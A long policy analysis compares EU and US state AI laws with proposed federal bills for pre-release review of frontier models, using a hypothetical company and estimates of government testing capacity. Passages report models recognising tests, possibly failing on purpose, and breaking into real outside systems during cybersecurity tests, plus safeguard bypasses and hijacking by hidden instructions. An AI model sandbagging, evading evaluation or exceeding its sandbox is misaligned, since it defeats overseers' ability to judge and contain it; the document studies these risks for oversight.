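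CSIS describes two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Models that reach 10^25 operations fall into the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", which has four further duties:

- evaluating the model;
- assessing and reducing its risks;
- reporting serious incidents;
- protecting the model with adequate cybersecurity.

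The EU's upper tier starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Epoch AI's list from May 2026 had three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's strictest duties would therefore apply to about eighteen of the listed models, while the state laws would apply to three. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, can also designate a model below the threshold if it poses a systemic risk. California's legislators considered and then abandoned a similar but slower process, in which the attorney general would have needed their permission to cover smaller developers.

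The AI Act presumes that a model reaching the 10^25 threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue otherwise when it notifies the Commission. The notice is due within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of the developer learning that it will. Because developers plan training runs in advance, the notice may well arrive before the model is finished. It covers a specific model, unlike the company filings in New York and Illinois.

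The Act's four main duties are broadly worded. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply. Signatories write a safety framework much like California's. Before putting an upper-tier model on the market, they also give the AI Office a report on its risks. The Code also calls for evaluation by outside experts, which the Act does not require.

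That last provision lets a company skip the outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. Both exceptions leave room for judgment, and the second will apply more often if qualified evaluators stay scarce. CSIS recounts a heated dispute over the provision. Companies objected that it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

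Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $600 million, or 200 times the highest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois.

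These powers do not create an approval requirement, because a developer can release its model if the Commission does nothing. The European system amounts to notification backed by a stop order, which the Commission would usually issue after customers had started using the model. The threat of an order may still have an effect before launch, since a company that expects objections has a reason to resolve them with the AI Office first.

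California requires Larkfield, with $200 million in revenue, to publish a web page. The EU requires more. Larkfield's model used twenty times the training compute that puts a model in the EU's upper tier, and that tier has no revenue cutoff. If Larkfield offers the model in Europe, it has to evaluate the model and assess and reduce its risks, and a regulator can order the model off the market.

### The four laws side by side

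| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Duty before release | Power to stop a release | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a transparency report by release day; large developers include risk assessment summaries | None in the statute; fines up to $1 million per violation | Short report only, with no fine for omitting it |
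| New York (from January 2027) | Same as California | As in California; large developers also need a current company filing | No express power; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million, and $1,000 a day for not filing | Short report only; academic research at the state's universities is exempt |
| Illinois (main duties from 2027 and 2028) | Same as California | As in New York; the annual audit from 2028 is not tied to releases | Same as New York | Short report only; no filing or audit |
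| European Union (enforceable since August 2026) | Presumed at 10^25 operations, or designation by the AI Office | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model and reduce its risks; Code signatories also submit a model report | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but release needs no prior approval | The tier depends on the model and not on revenue; models below the upper tier have lighter duties |

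## What would the mandatory reviews now proposed involve?

Bills before Congress range from requiring a company to publish a report on the day it releases a model to requiring it to get a license before release. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, probably starting from the current texts.

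Senators from both parties had already introduced a bill for such reviews in 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have tested frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The bill lapsed, and the current proposals differ on which agency should do the testing, or whether private firms should do it instead.

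### Testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed that the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, run the reviews. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the department would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing program for the most powerful models, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, a developer would have to hand over material such as the model's code, training data and weights.

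A company that released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill has no revenue cutoff, so the fine would also apply to Larkfield, the imaginary 300-person company with $200 million in annual revenue. Thirty days of fines would cost Larkfield at least $30 million, or 15% of a year's revenue. The same $30 million would be 0.15% of a year's revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

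The bill requires a company to take part in the program before releasing a model, but doesn't require the model to pass a test. A company that had handed over everything might argue that it could launch while the tests were still running. The department could reply that a company hasn't taken part until the tests are finished. Under the department's interpretation, how long the company waited would depend on how quickly the department worked.

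The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. A year later, its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### Access without approval

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the Secure AI Development Act in July 2026 as part of a larger package, which Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described shortly before its release. The bill would require developers to let the NSA examine a covered model at least 21 days before releasing it. Access under the voluntary federal process can last up to 30 days, so Warner's bill could mean a shorter wait, but developers could not decline the review.

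According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the bill has no training compute threshold and instead covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A new board based at NIST would develop the tests for this. The words "could be modified" would cover a model that is harmless as released but that someone could cheaply retrain to write cyberattacks. They would also leave a developer less certain whether its model is covered, since it would have to anticipate what other people might do with it.

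The developer would hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA could then run the model on its own computers, and could presumably remove the safeguards or retrain the model to see what an attacker might achieve. But the developer would have to trust the agency with a copy of its most valuable asset.

After testing, the NSA would send guidance, which the company could ignore. Larkfield could release its model after 21 days even if the NSA had a backlog and hadn't looked at it. A company that denied access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a warning and seven days to comply. The bill would also set up a public registry in which developers would have to list covered models before release.

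Warner has also proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would provide a longer access period of 45 days and create an AI Safety Board. Opponents blocked the bill in the Senate on September 29, 2026.

OpenAI endorsed a version of this approach in a blueprint published in June, which *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzes. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release and to finish by a deadline, but would not give the government power to block a model. The public benefit would depend on whether CAISI had the budget to meet the deadline.

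### The Senate negotiations

The most closely watched Senate proposal has no public text. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, were negotiating it in September 2026. Rozen (2026) reported its outline from aides and a lobbyist in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block models it considered unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

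Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the developer's products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

A duty of this kind can adapt to new dangers more easily than a list of required tests, since what is reasonable changes as knowledge improves. But Larkfield couldn't be sure it had complied until an official or a judge agreed. The secretary would also apparently decide when to ask for proof. If so, a model that nobody asked about could go on sale without any check. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted a firmer rule and called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models at the national laboratories.

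The talks had stalled by the end of September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz saying any committee vote would have to happen in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the new Congress. Trump is another obstacle. He said on September 14 that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign a bill creating new rules.

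### The FRONTIER Act

The proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, relies mainly on published reports and private auditors. In June 2026 they released the *Great American AI Act* discussion draft, which also covered subjects such as cybersecurity and worker training. In July they turned its rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026).

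The bill divides developers into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report by release day and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
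- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a private firm licensed by the Commerce Department.

Much of this copies the state laws, with some improvements. California lets each developer decide how demanding its framework is, whereas the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The June draft measured a company's size by revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million. The July bill lowers that threshold and adds a spending test, so it covers companies that have spent billions but sold little. But it drops the draft's protection for employees who report dangers.

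The verification organization would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model that would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster far too high, especially since the company would keep part of the benefit while people outside the company bore most of the loss.

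The organization would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would address any problems, and the organization would have seven more days to give its opinion on whether the company's plan was enough. The schedule is not tied to releases, so a very large developer could launch a model between two reports. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a major change to a model.

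It is unclear whether enough qualified firms exist. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it until one develops. The FRONTIER Act instead delays the duty to hire a verification organization until a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client, or later for a company that has only just reached the top tier. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin. To attract firms, the bill protects licensed ones from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit willful misconduct. This makes the business less risky to enter but also removes one reason for firms to be careful.

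The maximum penalty for an ordinary violation is $1 million for each day it continues. The US attorney general could enforce these penalties, as could state attorneys general who opted into the system, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation, but its law doesn't count each day separately.

### The emergency power

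The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which would stop a company from using distillation to get around the order.

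The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment and lasting no more than 45 days. The company would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this if there was no time. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

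A verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. Only the very large developers would have such an organization, so the secretary would have to learn of a danger at a company like Larkfield in another way, such as from an incident report.

### Plans for models still inside the company

Some recent proposals focus on what happens before or apart from release. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take emergency action. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), posted by Lieu's office, dates the bill to July 2026.

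In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, even if it never released the stronger model to the public. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, also from November 2026, proposes grading models by hazard level and stationing federal examiners at the companies.

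A coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies made similar demands in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). It asked for binding standards set by the government and for independent examination of models before internal and external deployment. The coalition argued that the companies' voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

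### One model under the strictest and lightest bills

The table shows what each proposal would mean for a company in the weeks before release. It includes Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the licensing bill, and the SAFE AI Act, the House draft that would put government evaluators inside companies.

| Proposal | Who reviews the model | Delay before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
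| MONITOR Act | Private verification organizations, under a public authority | Until the authority grants a license | Yes, by refusing a license |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Until the tests finish | Yes, by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | No fixed period | Only if the company does not comply |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Commerce Department, possibly with government auditors | Unsettled | Reported, with a challenge in federal court |
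| Warner's July bill | NSA | 21 days | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and verifiers, for larger developers | None | Only for imminent catastrophic risk |

The MONITOR Act is the strictest of these because a developer cannot launch if the authority does not respond. If the Act were in force and Larkfield submitted its model on March 1, it could launch on May 30, assuming 60 days for testing and another 30 for the licensing decision. But if the testers found a serious flaw on April 20 and Larkfield spent three weeks retraining the model, testing would start again on May 11 and end on July 10, and the license would arrive on August 9. Larkfield, which builds only one model a year, would then have lost more than five months.

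The FRONTIER Act requires the least of Larkfield before an ordinary launch. If the company has spent $800 million on AI development over three years, it is in the Act's lowest tier. On March 1 it posts its transparency report and releases the model. No official or auditor has to see the model first.

The same bill could be very demanding later. Suppose the model turns out to be able to disable power grids, and the secretary serves a provisional order on June 1. Larkfield has until June 11 to request a hearing, and if it asks on the last day, the secretary has until July 11 to decide. The provisional order expires on July 16. If the secretary issues a final order that day, it lasts until October 14 unless the secretary lifts or renews it, or a court intervenes. The two orders could keep the model off the market for 135 days and might also ban internal use. If Larkfield kept selling the model,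 the maximum penalties for 20 days would equal its annual revenue.

In the second scenario, customers had access for three months to a model capable of disabling power grids before anyone stopped it. A review before release might have found the danger, or it might have missed it and delayed Larkfield for nothing. Which bill is better depends heavily on how often tests catch dangers that the developer missed and how much harm can happen between a launch and an emergency order.

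### Should federal law replace state law?

Several of these proposals would also stop states from enforcing their own laws (pre-emption). Supporters argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state. Federal law can also do things that the state laws do not attempt, such as halting a dangerous model nationwide.

The June draft would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate their use (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). This was its most disputed provision. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that such sweeping pre-emption made it, as written, worse than no bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy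 group, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt a narrower set of state rules, those on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and decide which systems their own agencies buy. But its pre-emption would not expire.

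The bill's federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, but its limit on state laws protects developers of AI models of any size, a gap that could matter more than the missing date. The bill would place no duties on the roughly fifteen models that Epoch AI listed between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and it would prevent states from requiring their developers to publish catastrophic risk assessments. Congress would have to pass another law to close the gap, because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

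The simplest fix would be to pre-empt state laws only for models that the federal rules cover. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wanted to go further and let states add to the minimum Congress sets. That would preserve more protection, but the industry would lose much of the benefit of a federal law because developers would still face different rules in different states.

### Could officials abuse a power to block?

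A power to block releases could harm a company even if officials rarely used it. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, so an administration could hold up a release by a company whose executives had criticized it, or hint that it might. The company would find it hard to disprove a risk that has not yet materialized. Larkfield would be an easy target because it depends on one product.

The FRONTIER Act includes several protections against this. At a hearing, the secretary has to show the company the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. Congress must receive a copy of any order within three days. The secretary can't issue one provisional order after another on the same facts, and must lift an order once the danger has passed.

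These protections are weakest in the first weeks, when a company may need them most. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, conducts the hearing on the secretary's own order. The Under Secretary for AI Security, who would presumably have more technical expertise, must be consulted but has no veto. Except for certain constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. A disfavored company could lose up to 45 days of sales, two and a half times as many as Anthropic lost under the June directive, without a judge considering the evidence.

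The best reply to this objection is that the government already took Anthropic's models off the market in June without having to meet any published standard for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would bar all other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless they followed its procedure. This could be an improvement for a company worried about political interference. An administration might still try to avoid the limit by citing a different reason, such as ordinary export policy.

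Congress could further reduce the danger by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days. The judge would have to assess technical evidence quickly and might sometimes suspend a justified order. That risk seems acceptable, since the order could stay in force until the judge ruled.

### Would review restrain speech in advance?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from publishing something until an official allows it. Developers could argue that releasing a model is a form of publication. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the US government treated as an export requiring a license in the 1990s.

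Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said the government has more room to regulate code than ordinary writing, because code also makes computers do things.

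These cases give a developer only limited help. A programmer can read source code to learn how it works, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. The government could also argue that it is restricting what the model does, such as breaking into a computer, rather than an idea it expresses. Developers of open-weight models have a stronger claim because researchers study and modify published weights and share their own versions. A company that sells access to a closed model looks more like a service provider.

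If a court did treat a release as speech, it could test each bill against *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. That decision allowed prior review only if any delay was brief, a court could rule promptly, and the censor had to go to court and prove its case. Warner's 21-day access period would be easier to defend under this test than an open-ended license, because it ends on a fixed date and the NSA can't refuse a release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be more vulnerable because, although the secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, the company has to be the one to sue, and normally can do so only after a final order.

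The bill's transparency reports raise the opposite problem, since they force companies to speak. If a court struck down the reporting duties for that reason, the limits on state law could survive, because the bill doesn't make them depend on those duties.

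## What can testing before release establish, and who could do it?

Every review scheme assumes, correctly, that testers can learn something useful about a model before its public release. But they learn more when a test succeeds than when it fails. A tester who gets a model to break into a network has shown that the model can do it, while one who fails has shown only that one approach didn't work in the time available.

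### What testers do with a model

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary 300-person company, gives officials its new model for 30 days. The two sides first have to agree on which version the testers get, whether they can switch off its safeguards, and whose computers it runs on. This takes lawyers and security staff but almost no computing. If the model stays on Larkfield's servers, Larkfield may be able to see the test questions, which is a problem if they are classified. If the government takes a copy, it has to protect the weights from theft.

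The testers then run capability tests. Many of these are automatic: the model gets a task, such as breaking into a practice computer, and a program checks whether it succeeded. One engineer can start hundreds of them in an afternoon, so the main cost is computing. Building the tests takes far more labor, and for weapons it takes chemists or biologists with security clearances. Some of this work can happen outside government. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (CAISSI is CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

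Next, the testers try to draw out abilities that the standard tests missed, perhaps by giving the model better tools, clearer instructions, more time or some extra training. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Testers have to experiment to find the best setup. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. This step probably needs the most skilled labor, and a reviewer short of time will be tempted to cut it.

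Testers probe the safeguards by trying to make the version intended for the public help with things it should refuse. This work depends more on people with a talent for it than on computing power. It also requires secrecy, because a working bypass is dangerous until the developer blocks it.

Finally, the testers report to the developer and compare the model with earlier ones, since a score means little on its own. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has run the same cyber tests since 2023 and could therefore compare Anthropic's Mythos with older models on equal terms. But tests become less useful over time. IFP expects a good set to last for years, while the UK institute expects that, as models improve, practice networks without defenders will become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models.

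### The British tests of Mythos

The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute averaged the results of five attempts at each task and allowed up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

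The second kind of test was closer to a real attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts by one model could use a billion.

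Mythos Preview could not finish another practice network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. The institute warned against concluding much from this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial ones. The warning proved justified a month later, when the institute tested a newer version that finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

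The rise from three to six could easily be luck. With ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result matters more, because officials reassured by the April failure would have had to change their minds in May.

These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

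The April report advises organizations to install security updates and control access to their systems. It doesn't mention any change that Anthropic made to the model, or how many people and days the tests took. The report is good evidence that testing can inform defenders, but it doesn't show how often testing improves the model.

CAISI has also published evaluations, including one that covered several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek releases its weights, so testers can download a model without the company's cooperation, but only once it is public.

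### Why a pass is weak evidence

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Testers who try ten times will see no success about 90% of the time. An attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts without a success are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

The testers' budget matters as much as the number of attempts. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap evaluations can lead officials to underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A hostile state can outspend a government,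 though a criminal gang may not be able to.

Bengio and colleagues reported that models are getting better at recognizing tests. This makes results least reliable when testers want to know how a model chooses to behave. It matters less when testers openly tell a model to attack a practice network, as the UK institute did, although a model could in principle fail on purpose. Testers can make their tests more realistic or train the model to try harder, but neither method proves that they have seen everything the model can do.

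Even a perfect test covers only one version of a model with one set of tools. After release, the developer may update the model or connect it to email and company databases, and customers will build their own software around it. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Randolph Barr, a security executive, estimates that about a third of AI-related incidents involve problems specific to AI, such as hidden instructions that hijack a model, and says that no review before release catches them. That is an overstatement, since testers can try hidden instructions on an unreleased model, though not on products that customers build later.

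A review can also miss a harm it doesn't test for. The British MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that the institute's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualized images, according to Westminster Brief. The institute's main areas of testing include cyber, chemistry and biology, and even perfect tests in those areas could have missed Grok's ability to produce such images.

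### What a short review can catch

The best reply to these objections is that the worst safeguard failures are often the easiest to find. A bypass that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five attempts. Such a bypass also does the most damage, because thousands of people without special skills can find and use it. A month of testing by ten skilled people won't rule out an obscure bypass, but it should catch most of those that an unskilled user would find on launch day.

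There is some evidence that government testing before release works in practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models this way. The total doesn't show how serious they were, or how many the developers would have found themselves. Still, outside testers don't share a developer's incentive to stop looking in order to meet a launch date.

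This suggests that officials should treat a failed review as strong grounds for delay and a pass as modest reassurance. If Larkfield passed, officials could reasonably say that a capable team had looked for easy ways to misuse the model and found none, but they could not reasonably certify it as safe. A company that advertised a pass as proof of safety would mislead its customers.

### Dangers before a model is released

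A release review comes too late to prevent problems that occur while a model is still inside the company, and several occurred in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued recklessly. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that such incidents, which also involved OpenAI's models, put pressure on governments to regulate.

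A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is dangerous in ordinary use. The incidents showed that a model can also be dangerous when it treats a real situation as a test. Telling a model that nothing is real may help testers see what it can do, but it also removes a reason for the model to hold back if the test environment isn't fully isolated from real systems.

A review in the month before release would not have prevented this kind of accident, because developers run such tests throughout development. A government tester could also make the same mistake. If Larkfield's model escaped from an agency's practice network, the review would cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. Rules for containing tests, such as physically disconnecting the test network from the internet, would therefore help more here than a longer access period, and they would need to apply to government testers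 as well.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, the day before the September accord. Developers are well placed to catch such problems because they have the model for longer than any reviewer and know it better. But a duty to submit models before release never applies to a shelved model, even though the company could keep using it for its own work. Officials may most need to know about the models that developers consider too dangerous to sell.

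A law could close this gap by requiring review before the first serious internal use. Testers would then see the model months earlier, while it was still changing, and would probably have to test it again before release. That might double the work for each model. Examiners stationed inside the company could follow the changes more easily, but this arrangement would take even more staff.

### How much testing can the agencies afford?

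CAISI is very small for the job. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST lists CAISI's base budget as $11 million and requests $16 million more, enough to add 34 posts. The House Science Committee has approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need.

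The UK institute has far more resources. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversaw it, gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025). The government has since pledged another £120 million. The institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 leading models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. But it has no legal power to demand a model, and in July 2026 the new British government decided to break up DSIT. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganizations take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported.

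These figures allow a rough estimate of how many reviews each agency could run. IFP puts CAISI's working budget for fiscal 2026 at $15 million, including part of a federal loan that covered only 2025 and 2026, and the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. After covering computing, contractors and support staff in the proportions IFP uses, $15 million pays for about 30 technical employees. The estimate assumes that half of an agency's technical staff test models while the rest build tests and do research, and that one review takes ten testers 30 days. Each team of ten could then complete 12 reviews a year.

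Suppose the companies covered today submit 15 models a year in total, and a new law widens coverage so that the total rises to 150. The last two columns show the queue after a year if one agency had to review every model.

| Agency | Technical staff | Reviews per year | Models still waiting after a year | Wait for the last in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 budget | About 30 | 18 | 132 | More than 7 years |
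| CAISI, $27 million requested for 2027 | About 50 | 30 | 120 | 4 years |
| UK institute | About 100 | 60 | 90 | 18 months |

CAISI has just enough capacity to review 15 models a year, provided they don't all arrive in the same month. If 150 models a year needed approval, most developers would wait until their models were no longer worth selling. An access period with a fixed deadline would avoid this wait, but 132 of the 150 models would be released without a full review.

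The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. With five testers per review, CAISI could do 36 reviews a year, which would still leave 114 models waiting. CAISI completed about two evaluations a month up to May 2026, slightly more than the rate in the table, presumably because some were small. The UK institute has tested far fewer than 60 models a year, which suggests that a full review takes more people than the estimate assumes, or that much of the institute's staff does other work.

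By the same arithmetic, reviewing all 150 would take about 250 technical staff and $130 million a year. That is a small sum for the federal government but 13 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation, and hiring the testers would take time even with the money. Under NIST's request, its new AI scientists and specialists in offensive hacking would earn roughly $144,000 to $169,000, far below what leading laboratories offer. The House bill also caps the number of technical experts that CAISI could hire. Britain has attracted good people despite paying less than the private sector, so recruitment is not hopeless. Still, if a law widened coverage before CAISI had hired and trained its testers, the queue would form immediately.

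### Who else could test?

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head is now the center's acting director.

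Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more influence and money. Publishing the reports would help show who is right, because outsiders could compare what testers found with what officials did, but CAISI has stopped publishing them. NIST's budget request had set a target of four published reports on frontier models in 2027, or eight with the extra money. Congress could require a public summary of each review, with the dangerous details removed. This would cost little and make political interference easier to spot.

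Private testers could do some of the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This overlooks the government tests, but the vendors do have a conflict of interest, since one that finds too many problems may not be hired again. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to models, Larkfield could not choose a lenient one.

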